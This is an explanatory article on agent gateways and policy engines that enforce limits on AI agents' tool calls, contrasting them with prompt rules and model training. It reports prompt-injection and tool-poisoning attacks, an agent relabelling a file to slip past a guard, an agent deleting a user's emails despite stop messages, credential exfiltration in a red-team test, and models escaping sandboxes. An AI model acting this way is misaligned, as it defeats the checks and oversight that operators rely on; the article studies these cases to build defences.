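# Safety stops and gateway enforcement of tool use in deployed AI agents

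## What is an agent gateway?

An agent gateway is software that sits between an AI agent and its tools. When the agent tries to send an email, pay a refund or run a command, the request goes first to the gateway, which allows it, refuses it, or holds it for a person to review. The gateway is separate from the language model that drives the agent, so its limits apply whatever the model outputs. Engineers call this structural enforcement, as opposed to training or instructing the model to behave well.

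### The agent loop and the tool call

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot take actions such as making a payment on its own. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program called the harness, which runs the model in a loop. The harness puts together the model's context (its instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools) and calls the model. If the model replies with a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness stops the loop. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering article from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the harness calls every tool the same way, by sending a name and an input and receiving a string of text.

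The model's request is a tool call, a structured message that names a function and gives its arguments. A customer-service agent might produce a call to `process_refund` with an order number and the amount 750. The side effect, $750 leaving the company's account, happens only when another program executes the call, because the model cannot execute anything itself. A gateway sits between the proposed call and its execution.

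Tools come from many suppliers, so developers wanted one format for connecting them. The usual format is now the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP server publishes a list of its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. A client inside the harness fetches the list and shows it to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the server a `tools/call` message. MCP's July release notice reports close to half a billion monthly downloads of the project's main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

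MCP specifies how a tool call is sent but not who may make it. Its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its context alone. The specification recommends but does not require that a person always be able to deny a call, and it requires no particular interface for doing so. Microsoft pointed out in April 2026 that MCP has no built-in step that checks a call against a policy before the call runs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026), a paper that presents an open-source gateway, reports the same gap in most agent software. Many products log what agents do, the paper notes, but a log records a call only after the agent has attempted it, and by then the $750 may be gone.

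### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that may refund up to $500 on its own. A customer writes that a $750 coffee machine arrived broken and asks for a refund. The model reads the message, looks up the order and selects a full refund. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, documents a very similar agent in its *Policy Overview*, and the next steps follow that design.

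1. The model's output contains a call to `process_refund` with the order number and the amount 750.
2. The harness sends the call to the gateway as a `tools/call` message. An identity token goes with it, stating on whose behalf the call comes.
3. The gateway turns the token and the message into one authorization request. The request lists who is calling, which tool the call names, which gateway received it, and the arguments, including the amount.
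4. A policy engine, the part of the gateway that stores and evaluates the rules, compares the request with the policy. The policy here has a single rule: permit `process_refund` if the caller is the refund agent and the amount is at most 500. The request fails that condition and no other rule permits it. AWS's engine refuses whatever no rule permits (a convention known as default deny), so the answer is no.
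5. The gateway does not forward the call, and the refund service never hears of it. The harness receives a refusal and adds it to the model's context as the result of the call.
6. The loop continues. The model might now tell the customer that a colleague has to approve the refund, or it might propose a smaller one.

If the amount had been 450, as in AWS's example, the request would have matched the rule, and the refund service would have received the call and paid the refund.

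The engine applies the rule exactly as written. AWS's sample rule permits amounts *less than* 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. A shop that wants to allow refunds up to and including $500 has to write "at most" instead.

AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, a tutorial, has the developer try this out with a limit of $1,000: a call for $500 should go through and a call for $2,000 should not. The developer sends both calls by hand from a command line, with no model involved. The gateway's answer depends on the request and the policy, and it comes out the same whether the sender is a careful model, a confused one or a person typing. (The tutorial also switches off the check on the caller's identity, for simplicity, and warns readers to turn it on in production. Without that check, a rule about who may pay refunds has nothing to work on.)

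A gateway has to read a tool call's arguments as well as the tool's name. Since July 2026, Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages sent over the web have carried the name in a header, the outer part of a web request, so that a gateway can sort and authorize calls without opening the body. The name is enough to enforce a rule such as "this agent may never delete accounts", but not the refund limit, because the amount is in the body. A tool's developer can mark an argument to be copied into a separate header, but MCP allows this for whole numbers and not for the general number type, so a shop using this feature would have to express refunds in whole dollars or cents.

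Some gateways can also hold a call for human review instead of immediately allowing or blocking it. AEGIS marks a call that looks risky as "pending". The software then suspends the agent completely and checks every two seconds, for up to five minutes, whether a reviewer has clicked "allow" or "block". The shop might well prefer this for the coffee machine, with payments up to $500 approved automatically, those up to $2,000 held for a supervisor, and anything larger refused.

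### The same limit in the prompt

The shop could instead write the limit into the agent's instructions: "Never refund more than $500 without a supervisor's approval." This costs nothing, and a well-trained model will follow it most of the time.

When the limit is in the prompt, the model's output depends on it together with all the other text, including the other instructions, the order record and the customer's message. A customer who writes "your supervisor already approved this on the phone" can therefore influence whether the model follows the limit. The gateway compares the amount in the call with the limit and doesn't use the customer's message. A persuasive message can still change which call the model proposes, but a call for 750 exceeds a limit of 500 regardless of the message.

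The drawback is that the gateway's rule can't make inferences from the conversation. If the supervisor really did approve the refund on the phone, the model might be able to work that out from what was said, but the rule would still block the refund.

Microsoft tested prompt-only rules internally with 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 legitimate, and found a policy violation rate of 26.67%. The company published the figure while announcing its own enforcement product, and any such rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers choose. The result is decent evidence that prompt-only rules can fail under attack, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often they would fail in a particular organization.

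A developer can put the limit in both the prompt and the gateway. The prompt lets the agent tell the customer straight away that a $750 refund needs approval, without first trying the refund and having the gateway refuse it. The gateway still enforces the limit if the agent doesn't follow the prompt.

### Deciding on a call and stopping an agent

A gateway normally handles a single tool call before it runs, whereas a safety stop halts work an agent has already started, for example by pausing one run or shutting off every tool at once.

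The difference between gateway enforcement and a stop shows when the agent does something that no rule forbids. Suppose it starts paying $400 refunds to everyone who has ever complained. Each call is under the limit, so the gateway allows it. After sixty refunds, an employee notices and stops the agent, which prevents further refunds but does not recover the $24,000 already paid. Enforcement can prevent harm, but only where somebody has written a rule against it, while a stop can end behaviour that nobody foresaw once somebody notices it.

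Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit lists per-call enforcement and "kill switches" as separate features, but in practice both can use the same mechanism. An operator can stop an agent by having the gateway refuse every call, and when AEGIS holds a call for review, the whole agent pauses until the reviewer decides. The useful distinction is whether the person is deciding about one call or the agent's whole run.

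### Where gateways are on offer

Cloud platforms sell gateways as a service. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers in thirteen AWS regions could attach policies to a gateway, and stressed that security or compliance teams can set the rules without changing the agent's code. Companies have long run gateways in front of ordinary web services, but Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) explains that those check whether a client may reach an address, while an agent gateway checks whether an agent may make a particular call, with particular arguments, for a particular user.

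Some gateways are also open source. Microsoft's toolkit, in public preview as of April 2026, runs between the MCP client and the tool servers and can allow a call, deny it or require approval. AEGIS hooks into the client libraries of 14 agent frameworks and sends each call to a separate gateway for a decision. Coding agents tend to have a similar check inside the harness itself. Arize's *What Is a Harness*, a software vendor's primer, describes Cursor, Claude Code, Windsurf and Codex as having independently arrived at a tool-calling loop with a permission layer.

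These products put the check in different places, and this affects which calls they can stop. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS, for instance, does not protect against calls made outside the client library it hooks into. For over fifty years, computer security has had a standard for judging such arrangements.

### The reference monitor

Around 1970 the US Air Force wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer. It now had to guard not only against outsiders breaking in but also against users with legitimate accounts who might write programs to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do.

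An agent gateway is very nearly the design Anderson's panel described, with an agent in place of the user's program and tools in place of files and devices. The panel designed for a program that might be hostile. Yuan and colleagues likewise treat the language model as an untrusted component, whether a bad call comes from an attacker's planted text or from the model's own faulty reasoning.

In Anderson's account, the concept presupposes that the system has reliably identified each user, that communications are protected and that the hardware works. It also takes the list of permissions as given. If the shop's limit is set at $500 but should have been $50, a perfect monitor will still enforce $500. So when a gateway checks every call, the harm that still gets through depends mostly on the policy, which a better monitor would not correct.

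Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to verify.

The monitor must **always be invoked**. If the check is off for some programs, those programs become part of the security system and need the same scrutiny as the monitor. Anderson's cautionary example was a Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended.

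The general condition is called complete mediation, a term security researchers were using by 1975. It requires a check of authority on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. For an agent, this means that every action with a side effect passes through the gateway. The refund agent breaks the condition if it can also run commands on a machine where the refund service's password is stored in a file, because it could then pay the $750 directly. One remedy is to keep the password out of the agent's reach. In Anthropic's hosted agents, a proxy fetches the credentials for MCP tools from a vault and makes the outside call itself, so the harness never handles them. If the refund service accepts only a credential that the gateway alone can use, the agent can't issue a refund by bypassing the gateway. Asking which actions never reach the gateway is therefore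 asking whether mediation is complete. Whether a cancelled agent really stops also depends partly on complete mediation, because the stop may not reach work that the agent has already handed to another program.

**Small enough to verify.** Anderson wanted a mechanism that people could analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. GCOS III failed this requirement too. Even if the whole operating system counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify completely. A one-line refund rule easily meets the requirement. A long list of patterns for spotting dangerous commands is harder to verify, so it matters how fixed rules reach a decision and how much they catch in tests. A judge model, a second language model that judges the first one's calls, does not meet the requirement at all. Operators who use one for calls that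 fixed rules cannot decide give up this kind of assurance for better judgement. Those who test the controls before relying on them are trying to recover some of it.

A gateway must be **tamper-proof**, because a check that the attacker can alter is worth nothing. Anderson thought this too obvious to need much argument. Neither the agent nor anyone who writes to it should be able to edit the policy or switch off the engine. Deciding who may use or lift a safety stop is therefore a matter of security as well as management. A limit that exists only in the prompt lacks this protection, because the customer's message arrives in the same context as the rule and can sway the model that has to apply it.

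## Why not rely on training the model?

A well-trained model rarely proposes a $750 refund when its instructions set a limit of $500. If training could ensure that it never did, the shop would not need a gateway. Model developers work towards this by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it tends to follow instructions, decline harmful requests and disregard orders planted in the material it reads. A limit written in the prompt also depends on this training, since nothing else makes the model act on the text.

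Training changes which calls the model proposes, and enforcement changes which of those calls take effect. An operator who counts only the bad refunds that went through can't tell whether a low count came from training or enforcement.

### Two ways to reach zero violations

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) recorded attempts and outcomes separately. In the main experiment, a language model planned a task for an organization called Alpha, using a confidential file. Either a specialist inside Alpha or one at another organization, Beta, could do the work. Sending the file to Beta broke the rules unless Alpha approved it or had authorized a way of sanitizing the file first. To increase the incentive to break the rule, Abdullah X lowered the payoff for using the inside specialist in steps from 10 to 2 and kept the payoff for using Beta at 10. Sending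 the file with approval had a payoff of 9, so an agent could follow the rule and still get nearly the full payoff.

Four models went through 96 scenarios under each of six arrangements, which makes 384 episodes per arrangement.

| What governed the agent | Episodes that broke the rule | Tasks completed within the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 86.5% |
| Short rule in the prompt | 27 (7.0%) | 90.9% |
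| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule and the file's original permission in the prompt | 7 (1.8%) | 93.5% |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) | 93.2% |
| Guard that checks the file's original restriction | 0 | 95.6% |

No violations occurred with either the detailed rule in the prompt (a "constitutional prompt") or the guard that checked the original restriction (a "provenance guard"). The models never tried to break the rule under the constitutional prompt, but under the provenance guard they tried in 51 episodes, about as often as models with no rule at all. The guard blocked every attempt. A blocked agent could still choose another action, and in 44 of the 51 episodes it went on to finish the task properly.

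So a good prompt, backed by ordinary training, can do as well as a guard, and with no wasted attempts. But the evidence for the prompt is weaker, because even after 384 episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 1%. The guard had no violations because it blocks any transfer that contradicts the recorded restriction, whatever the model proposes.

Across three phrasings of the task with the same meaning, agents broke the rule in 25.0% of episodes when they were not given it, 1.7% with the constitutional prompt and none with the provenance guard. In a smaller set of hard cases on three further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4.1, agents never broke the rule with either the prompt or the guard. It is also hard to predict which prompt will work. The prompt that gave the detailed rule and the file's original permission did worse than the constitutional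 prompt, even though it contained more information.

Guards fail differently from trained models, because a flaw in a guard lets through every agent that finds it until somebody fixes it. The weaker guard in the experiment read the file's current label, and in some scenarios an agent could change that label by converting or relabelling the file. All 22 violations under this guard happened in those scenarios, 18 of them by DeepSeek V3.2. In one run, it wrote that the current policy blocked the more valuable outside route, then relabelled the file and sent it to Beta, and the guard let it through. A refund gateway would have the same flaw if it accepted any refund marked "approved" in an order record that the agent itself could edit.

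The results of 0 and 22 don't show that prompts work better than guards in general. The setting was artificial, with at most six actions per episode and no attacker. The constitutional prompt included a warning that relabelling a file does not lift its restriction, while the agents under the weaker guard were told which record the guard checked.

### Permission inside and outside the context

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) studied an agent that manages files and has a tool for deleting them. Permission to delete is a token, a short record of which action is allowed, where and until when, stamped with a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute. Leong used the token in two ways. The first was to put it in the system prompt and tell the model that dangerous calls require it. This is only advice, since the model can propose the call anyway. The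 second was to have the program that runs the tools check for a valid token before carrying out any dangerous call.

In one test, a trusted component had signed a record containing an attacker's instruction to delete files, so the record looked genuine. Even with the token in the context, four OpenAI models attempted the deletion in 62% to 100% of trials. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano, the external check stopped every call because the component that had signed the record could not issue tokens. For GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, the check did not cover the requested action, which reached the tool in 38% and 100% of trials, respectively.

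Leong later ran GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against a real directory of files, with tokens that the models never saw. The models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folder, and the check blocked every attempt. Of these attempts, 34 used a symbolic link, a shortcut inside the permitted folder that leads out of it. A simpler check that compared only the text of the path would have allowed all 34. Leong calls this a test that the check works as designed, and it does not measure how well the check would withstand a determined attacker.

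When the planted instruction named a target *inside* the permitted folder, the deletion went ahead in 31 of 42 trials, and in 36 of 42 after Leong raised an output-length limit that had been cutting Claude off. The token allowed deletions in that folder, so the check let them through. Only the model's own judgement could have prevented these deletions, and it seldom prevented them.

Leong's exact percentages call for some caution because the paper's second version withdraws several headline claims of the first, and no data or code accompanies it. The main contrast still holds, because a runtime that blocks calls without a token will block them however often the agent attempts them.

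The model's behavior depended heavily on how the attack was worded. GPT-5.5 never carried out the deletion when the attack used phrases such as "SYSTEM-ROOT" and "OVERRIDE", but it did so in 84% of trials when the attack was a calm request to clear temporary files. The system prompt in these trials did not itself forbid deletion, so obeying the calm request was fairly reasonable. Still, a developer who had tested only the attack with the suspicious phrases would have concluded that the model was safe.

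### Rules that fade over a long run

Models can also break a rule with no attacker present, because the user stated it a long time ago. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 103 such scenarios in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*. A user might ask an agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. They then work on other, harmless tasks before the user asks the agent to resume the cleanup. The researchers varied the length of the conversation in between and whether the user repeated the rule at the end.

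GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in about 1% of runs when the conversation was short, or when it was long and the user repeated the rule. When the conversation was long and the user did not repeat the rule, it did so in 12.4% of runs. Shen and colleagues also found that GPT-5.5 worked safely with the rule repeated but unsafely without it in 11.5% of cases. Across seven models, this share ranged from 6.8% to 27.8%. The long conversations held only about 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which is short for an agent that works all day.

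In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that the agent trashed and archived hundreds of emails while she sent it messages telling it to stop. She could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer hosting it to kill its processes.

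The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* describes compaction as the software compressing or summarizing the context of a long session so that the agent can continue. Yue said her instruction got lost during this process.

This is the user's own diagnosis, and some of it remains unclear. When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered the rule, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question restated the rule, so the reply is poor evidence of what was in the context during the deletions. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find from the agent's files, and that she might have missed one. On either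 account, the rule existed only as text for the model to read, as did the "hard rule" that the agent wrote into its memory file as a remedy.

A gateway's policy sits outside the model's context, so compaction can't remove it. If the gateway had required Yue to approve every deletion, and the agent had had no other route to her mail, it could not have deleted the emails on its own. But someone has to put the rule into the policy first. Yue gave her instruction in conversation, as people usually do, and an ordinary gateway would not have added it to its policy.

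Shen and colleagues tried to automate that step. In their system, STAR-Guard, a language model extracts safety rules from the conversation and stores them separately. When a task related to a rule comes up, the system puts that rule back into the context, and a deterministic check then compares each proposed action with the rule before the action runs. With both parts, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

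The researchers tested the parts separately on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, which had a failure rate of 27.8% without any defence. Restoring the rule to the context cut the rate to 3.7%, and the external check alone cut it to 1.7%. Using both gave 1.9%, and the model completed more tasks safely than with either part alone. Reminding the model of the rule therefore achieved most of the reduction in failures that the check did. The check also relies on a language model to extract the rules, so it can enforce only the rules that model extracts.

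Forgetting a rule is one form of what Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*. A rule stated at the start weakens as work passes through summaries, tools and other agents. In their example, an instruction not to delete anything outside one folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files". They replayed 4,979 recorded runs in which groups of agents handled private data. Filtering the final answer cut the share of runs that leaked data there from 27.2% to 2.9%, but 68.8% still leaked data in messages between agents. Also checking internal messages and memory writes cut the share of runs with any leak from 68.9% to 5.7%. Because the runs were recordings, they can't show how the agents would have reacted to having their messages censored.

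Li and colleagues propose keeping rules as formal records outside the model. They also address the objection that many instructions, such as "be careful with this data", cannot be translated into anything a program can check. They would formalize a rule only when it decides whether a critical action may go ahead. That seems right, but it leaves all the vague instructions to the model.

### Who can change each control, and how fast

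The shop can change its gateway's rules in an afternoon. Suppose it discovers on a Friday that fraudsters are asking for refunds onto gift cards. It can add a rule against them the same day, and the rule applies from the next call. (So does a typing error that turns 500 into 5,000.)

The shop can't change the model's training in the same way, because the weights usually belong to another company. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software-engineering agents and surveyed 80 more. Teams typically started with an existing model and adjusted the prompt, and trained the model further only when that was not enough. Few considered training a model from scratch.

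But the provider can change the model without the shop doing anything. Lyu and colleagues use the phrase "change nothing, change everything" for shifts in an agent's behaviour after a model update when its builders have left their code, prompts and tools alone. Leong measured such a difference under a single model name. In one test condition, GPT-4.1 carried out the forbidden deletion in 16 of 74 trials on one version of the provider's backend and in 1 of 126 on another.

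New releases are usually better, but not in every respect. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, although it refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often. An operator who relies on the model's behaviour therefore has to test it again after each update, while a refund limit in the gateway still applies in the same way.

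### What training does better

Training has still improved a great deal. Prompt injection is the clearest case, because developers publish figures for it. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, a single strong attack succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering article from May 2026, reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts. The tests may have used different attacks, so these figures can't show exactly how much resistance improved, but the improvement is clearly large.

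In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic also found Claude Sonnet 5 more resistant to prompt injection than Sonnet 4.6.

Such figures depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that in tests of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 attacks in a constrained coding environment failed. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, attackers allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 57.1% of cases, even with extra safeguards on. The shop would want the figure for an agent that reads customers' emails.

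Training's other advantage is that it covers situations for which nobody wrote a rule. Suppose a customer asks for a $450 refund to a new bank account, an hour after someone changed the email address on the order. No single fact breaks the shop's policy, so the gateway allows the payment. A model that has learned to recognize fraud may detect the suspicious combination and flag the request for review.

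Leong's results offer some evidence that models do this. When a forged notice in the agent's memory ordered a deletion, Anthropic's models did not comply in any of more than 2,400 trials, although the system prompt did not prohibit deleting files. Avoiding the delete tool altogether would produce the same result, but that can't fully explain Claude Sonnet 5's behavior, since it carried out legitimate deletions in 49 of 50 trials when it had enough room for its output. This kind of judgement can also fail. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted most of Leong's attacks, but obeyed in 69.3% of trials when the delete instruction was the third item in a list of routine chores.

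### A harmful request from the user

Training against prompt injection teaches a model to follow its user and to distrust instructions from elsewhere. That does not help when the harmful instruction comes from the user. In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested this in an internal exercise by emailing an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent, under the pretext of an ordinary request for help. Most of the prompt was routine setup, but one step was to read a file of cloud passwords, encode the contents and send them to an outside address.

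The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent off the passwords in 24 of them.

Anthropic explains that its model-level defences judge actions against the user's intent, and here the user had given the instruction. The company adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. More training might still help somewhat, for instance by making the model check with the user before any step that sends passwords to a stranger. But people who maintain servers routinely move credentials for good reasons, and a model that stopped to check each time would be of little use to them.

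Anthropic concluded that only controls on the agent's environment are reliable in such a case. Limiting which network addresses the agent can reach (egress control) blocks the transmission no matter who asked for it, and limiting which files it can open keeps it from reading the passwords. Neither control would help the shop if an attacker fooled an employee into requesting forty refunds of $450, each under the refund limit.

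### Would better training make gateways unnecessary?

The case for retiring gateways is that models are getting better at resisting attacks. The attack success rate after 100 attempts fell from 63% to 5–6% between two Claude models only a few versions apart, and newer models do better still. Rules also block legitimate work and need upkeep. Builders told Lyu and colleagues that the fixed procedures and fallbacks they had put around a weak model held back the stronger model that replaced it. One of them called such mechanisms "shackles". If models keep improving, the $500 limit may one day hold them back too.

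Anthropic argues that risk depends on how likely a failure is and how much damage it can do. Training makes failures less likely, but as models improve, people give them more access, which increases the potential damage. The company says its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to consider a year earlier. Anthropic makes this argument even though it sells models and has a reason to praise their training.

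A more reliable model can still raise the expected loss if it also gets more access. Suppose a shop's agent makes a wrong payment once in 1,000 times and can pay out at most $500. The expected loss is then at most 50 cents per payment. If the next model is a hundred times more reliable, but the shop trusts it with supplier invoices of up to $1 million, the expected loss could be as high as $10 per payment. This argument depends on the access growing. If the shop keeps the better model on small refunds, the expected loss falls to at most half a cent, and the gateway has less loss to prevent.

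The risk of a violation also grows with the number of actions. Shen and colleagues show that if every opportunity for a violation carries a probability of at least ε, whatever has happened before, then the probability of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1% and 1,000 opportunities, that is at least 63%. They also prove that an agent that runs forever is certain to commit a violation if the sum of the minimum probabilities over all opportunities is infinite. Any constant minimum above zero meets this condition, however small. If the probability shrinks fast enough for the sum to stay finite, the agent may never commit a violation. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that training could be enough, but the failure rate would have to keep falling that fast, which is a demanding standard.

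Even if a model met the standard, this would be hard to confirm. After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials under realistic conditions, all without a failure, and testers would have to repeat them after the next model update.

Greater capability also brings new problems. Anthropic observes that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, and reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox (an environment meant to confine them) to complete a task. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. These cases also show that restrictions can fail, which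 is a reason to build ones that hold against a capable agent rather than to drop them.

Better training does make some rules unnecessary. If the shop makes the agent ask before every refund over $20 because an early model kept misreading receipts, that rule should go once the model reads receipts reliably. Lyu and colleagues recommend separating safeguards that only make up for a model's current weaknesses from those that will still be needed later. In their survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits below the prompt, for example by intercepting tool calls and restricting access. The $500 limit will still be needed after the model improves. Many shops set a similar limit for human staff they trust completely, because it also caps what a stolen login or a convincing fraudster can cost them.

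## How do fixed rules decide a tool call?

Fixed rules work like a mathematical function. The inputs are the tool's name, the arguments, the caller's identity, the policy and whatever information the gateway has about the current state, and the output is allow, hold or deny. The rules can use only the facts that someone has set up the system to provide.

Rule languages differ mainly in which facts they can use. The simplest can use only the call being checked. Others can also use the company's records, earlier calls in the session, or the sources that influenced the call. Each added type of fact lets rules catch harms that simpler ones miss, but makes the gateway harder to verify.

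### Permit, forbid and default deny

The AWS refund gateway described earlier uses Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for authorization rules. A Cedar rule has an effect (`permit` or `forbid`), a scope and usually a condition. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the scope covers the principal (who is calling), the action (which tool) and the resource (which gateway). The condition can test the call's arguments and details from the caller's identity token. The shop could write its $500 limit like this, with the gateway's address shortened:

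```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The ban on gift-card refunds is a second rule:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___process_refund",
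  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
)
when { context.input.method == "gift_card" };
```

The bare word `principal` matches every caller. (Without its condition, this rule would refuse every refund, and a similar rule covering all tools can serve as a stop.)

The engine checks a call against all the rules. If any forbid rule matches, it denies the call. If no forbid rule matches and at least one permit rule does, it allows the call. If nothing matches, it denies the call by default. Three calls from the refund agent come out as follows:

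| Call | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 to the original card | Matches | Does not match | Allow |
| $750 to the original card | Does not match, amount too high | Does not match | Deny by default |
| $200 to a gift card | Matches | Matches | Deny, because forbid wins |

The engine denies the $750 refund only because no rule permits it. If the shop later adds a rule that permits supervisors to refund up to $2,000, a supervisor can make the same refund. But no new permit rule can allow the gift-card refund, because a forbid rule blocks it. To make an exception, the shop has to change the forbid rule, for instance by adding an `unless` clause. That clause only keeps the forbid rule from applying, so the call still needs a permit rule.

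The order of Cedar rules does not affect the decision. Many firewalls instead apply the first matching rule in a numbered list. An administrator can easily add an exception by putting it above the general rule, but the effect of each rule depends on everything above it, and a misplaced rule can let through traffic that should be blocked. In Cedar, a new forbid rule can only reduce the set of allowed calls, and a new permit rule can only enlarge it. A security team can therefore ban gift-card refunds without studying the rest of the policy, which in AWS's service can run to 1,000 rules.

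Cedar returns only allow or deny, so it cannot by itself hold a call for review. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends that a person review high-risk changes before they run. Microsoft's toolkit has a separate "require approval" outcome for this. Alternatively, a rule can deny the call until an approval is on record, but such a rule depends on stored information about earlier events.

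### Which tools the agent can see

The bluntest limit is to leave a tool off the agent's list. AWS's gateway applies the policy when the agent requests the list of tools, and includes a tool if the policy could permit some call to it. The refund agent's list includes `process_refund`, because small refunds are allowed, but not a tool for deleting accounts if no rule permits its use. The gateway can't check the refund amount until the agent makes a call, so it may still refuse a call to a listed tool.

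Hiding a tool also keeps its description out of the model's context. The tool's supplier writes that description, and the model may follow it as though it came from the developer. Suppose the shop connects a parcel-tracking tool whose description includes an instruction to pay every customer a $450 goodwill refund first. Security researchers call this attack tool poisoning. The $500 limit would not stop those refunds.

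Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit scans tool definitions before they reach the model and flags or blocks suspicious ones. It looks for hidden instructions, other adversarial patterns, and typosquatting, in which a malicious tool's name closely imitates a trusted one. Detecting these is much harder than comparing a number with 500, and Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rate for the scanner. A supplier could also publish a harmless description and put hidden instructions in the tool's results, so the toolkit checks results before passing them to the agent.

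*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026), a paper on an open-source agent runtime, lists two further safeguards against poisoned tool descriptions: tracking where each tool came from and letting the user review what the tool can do.

### Arguments and records

Rules can limit arguments such as amounts, recipients and destinations. The policy language Cedar supports only simple tests. It can match text with a wildcard but not with regular expressions, and it represents fractions as decimals with at most four places. AWS argues that external rules work at scale only if they are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

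But the arguments alone don't show whether a refund is due. A call for $400 might name an order worth $30, an order that belongs to another customer, or one that the shop has already refunded. To catch these cases, the rule needs the order record, and it must not get the record's contents from the model. If `process_refund` had an `order_total` argument that the model filled in, a rule comparing the refund with the total would only be comparing two model outputs, and a confused or manipulated model could make them agree.

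*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against rules before they run, using facts from the results of real tool calls. In the paper's policy for an online shop, the agent must look up an order before changing anything. FORGE reads the original payment method and the order's status from the result. It then allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card on the customer's profile. After a return goes through, it blocks further changes to the order.

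Other facts appear only in the conversation, such as whether the customer agreed to an exchange. FORGE checks the customer's own messages for these, so the model can't just invent the customer's consent. But FORGE still has to recognize the customer's wording, and it can't tell whether the customer is being truthful. In one airline test, the simulated customer first says a booking was accidental, which doesn't qualify for cancellation, and then cites a "change of plans". FORGE's rule can still check the reservation's cabin class and booking time, which don't depend on what the customer says.

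### Rules that remember earlier calls

Plain Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a rule that allows one $400 refund also allows sixty of them. Microsoft acknowledged in April 2026 that its toolkit had a similar gap and did not yet link individually allowed calls that together form a malicious sequence.

In August 2026 AWS released Dogwood, an open-source language whose rules can refer to what the agent has already done. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* now uses Dogwood as the language for AgentCore policies. Every valid Cedar rule is also a valid Dogwood rule. Dogwood still denies by default, and forbid rules still take priority.

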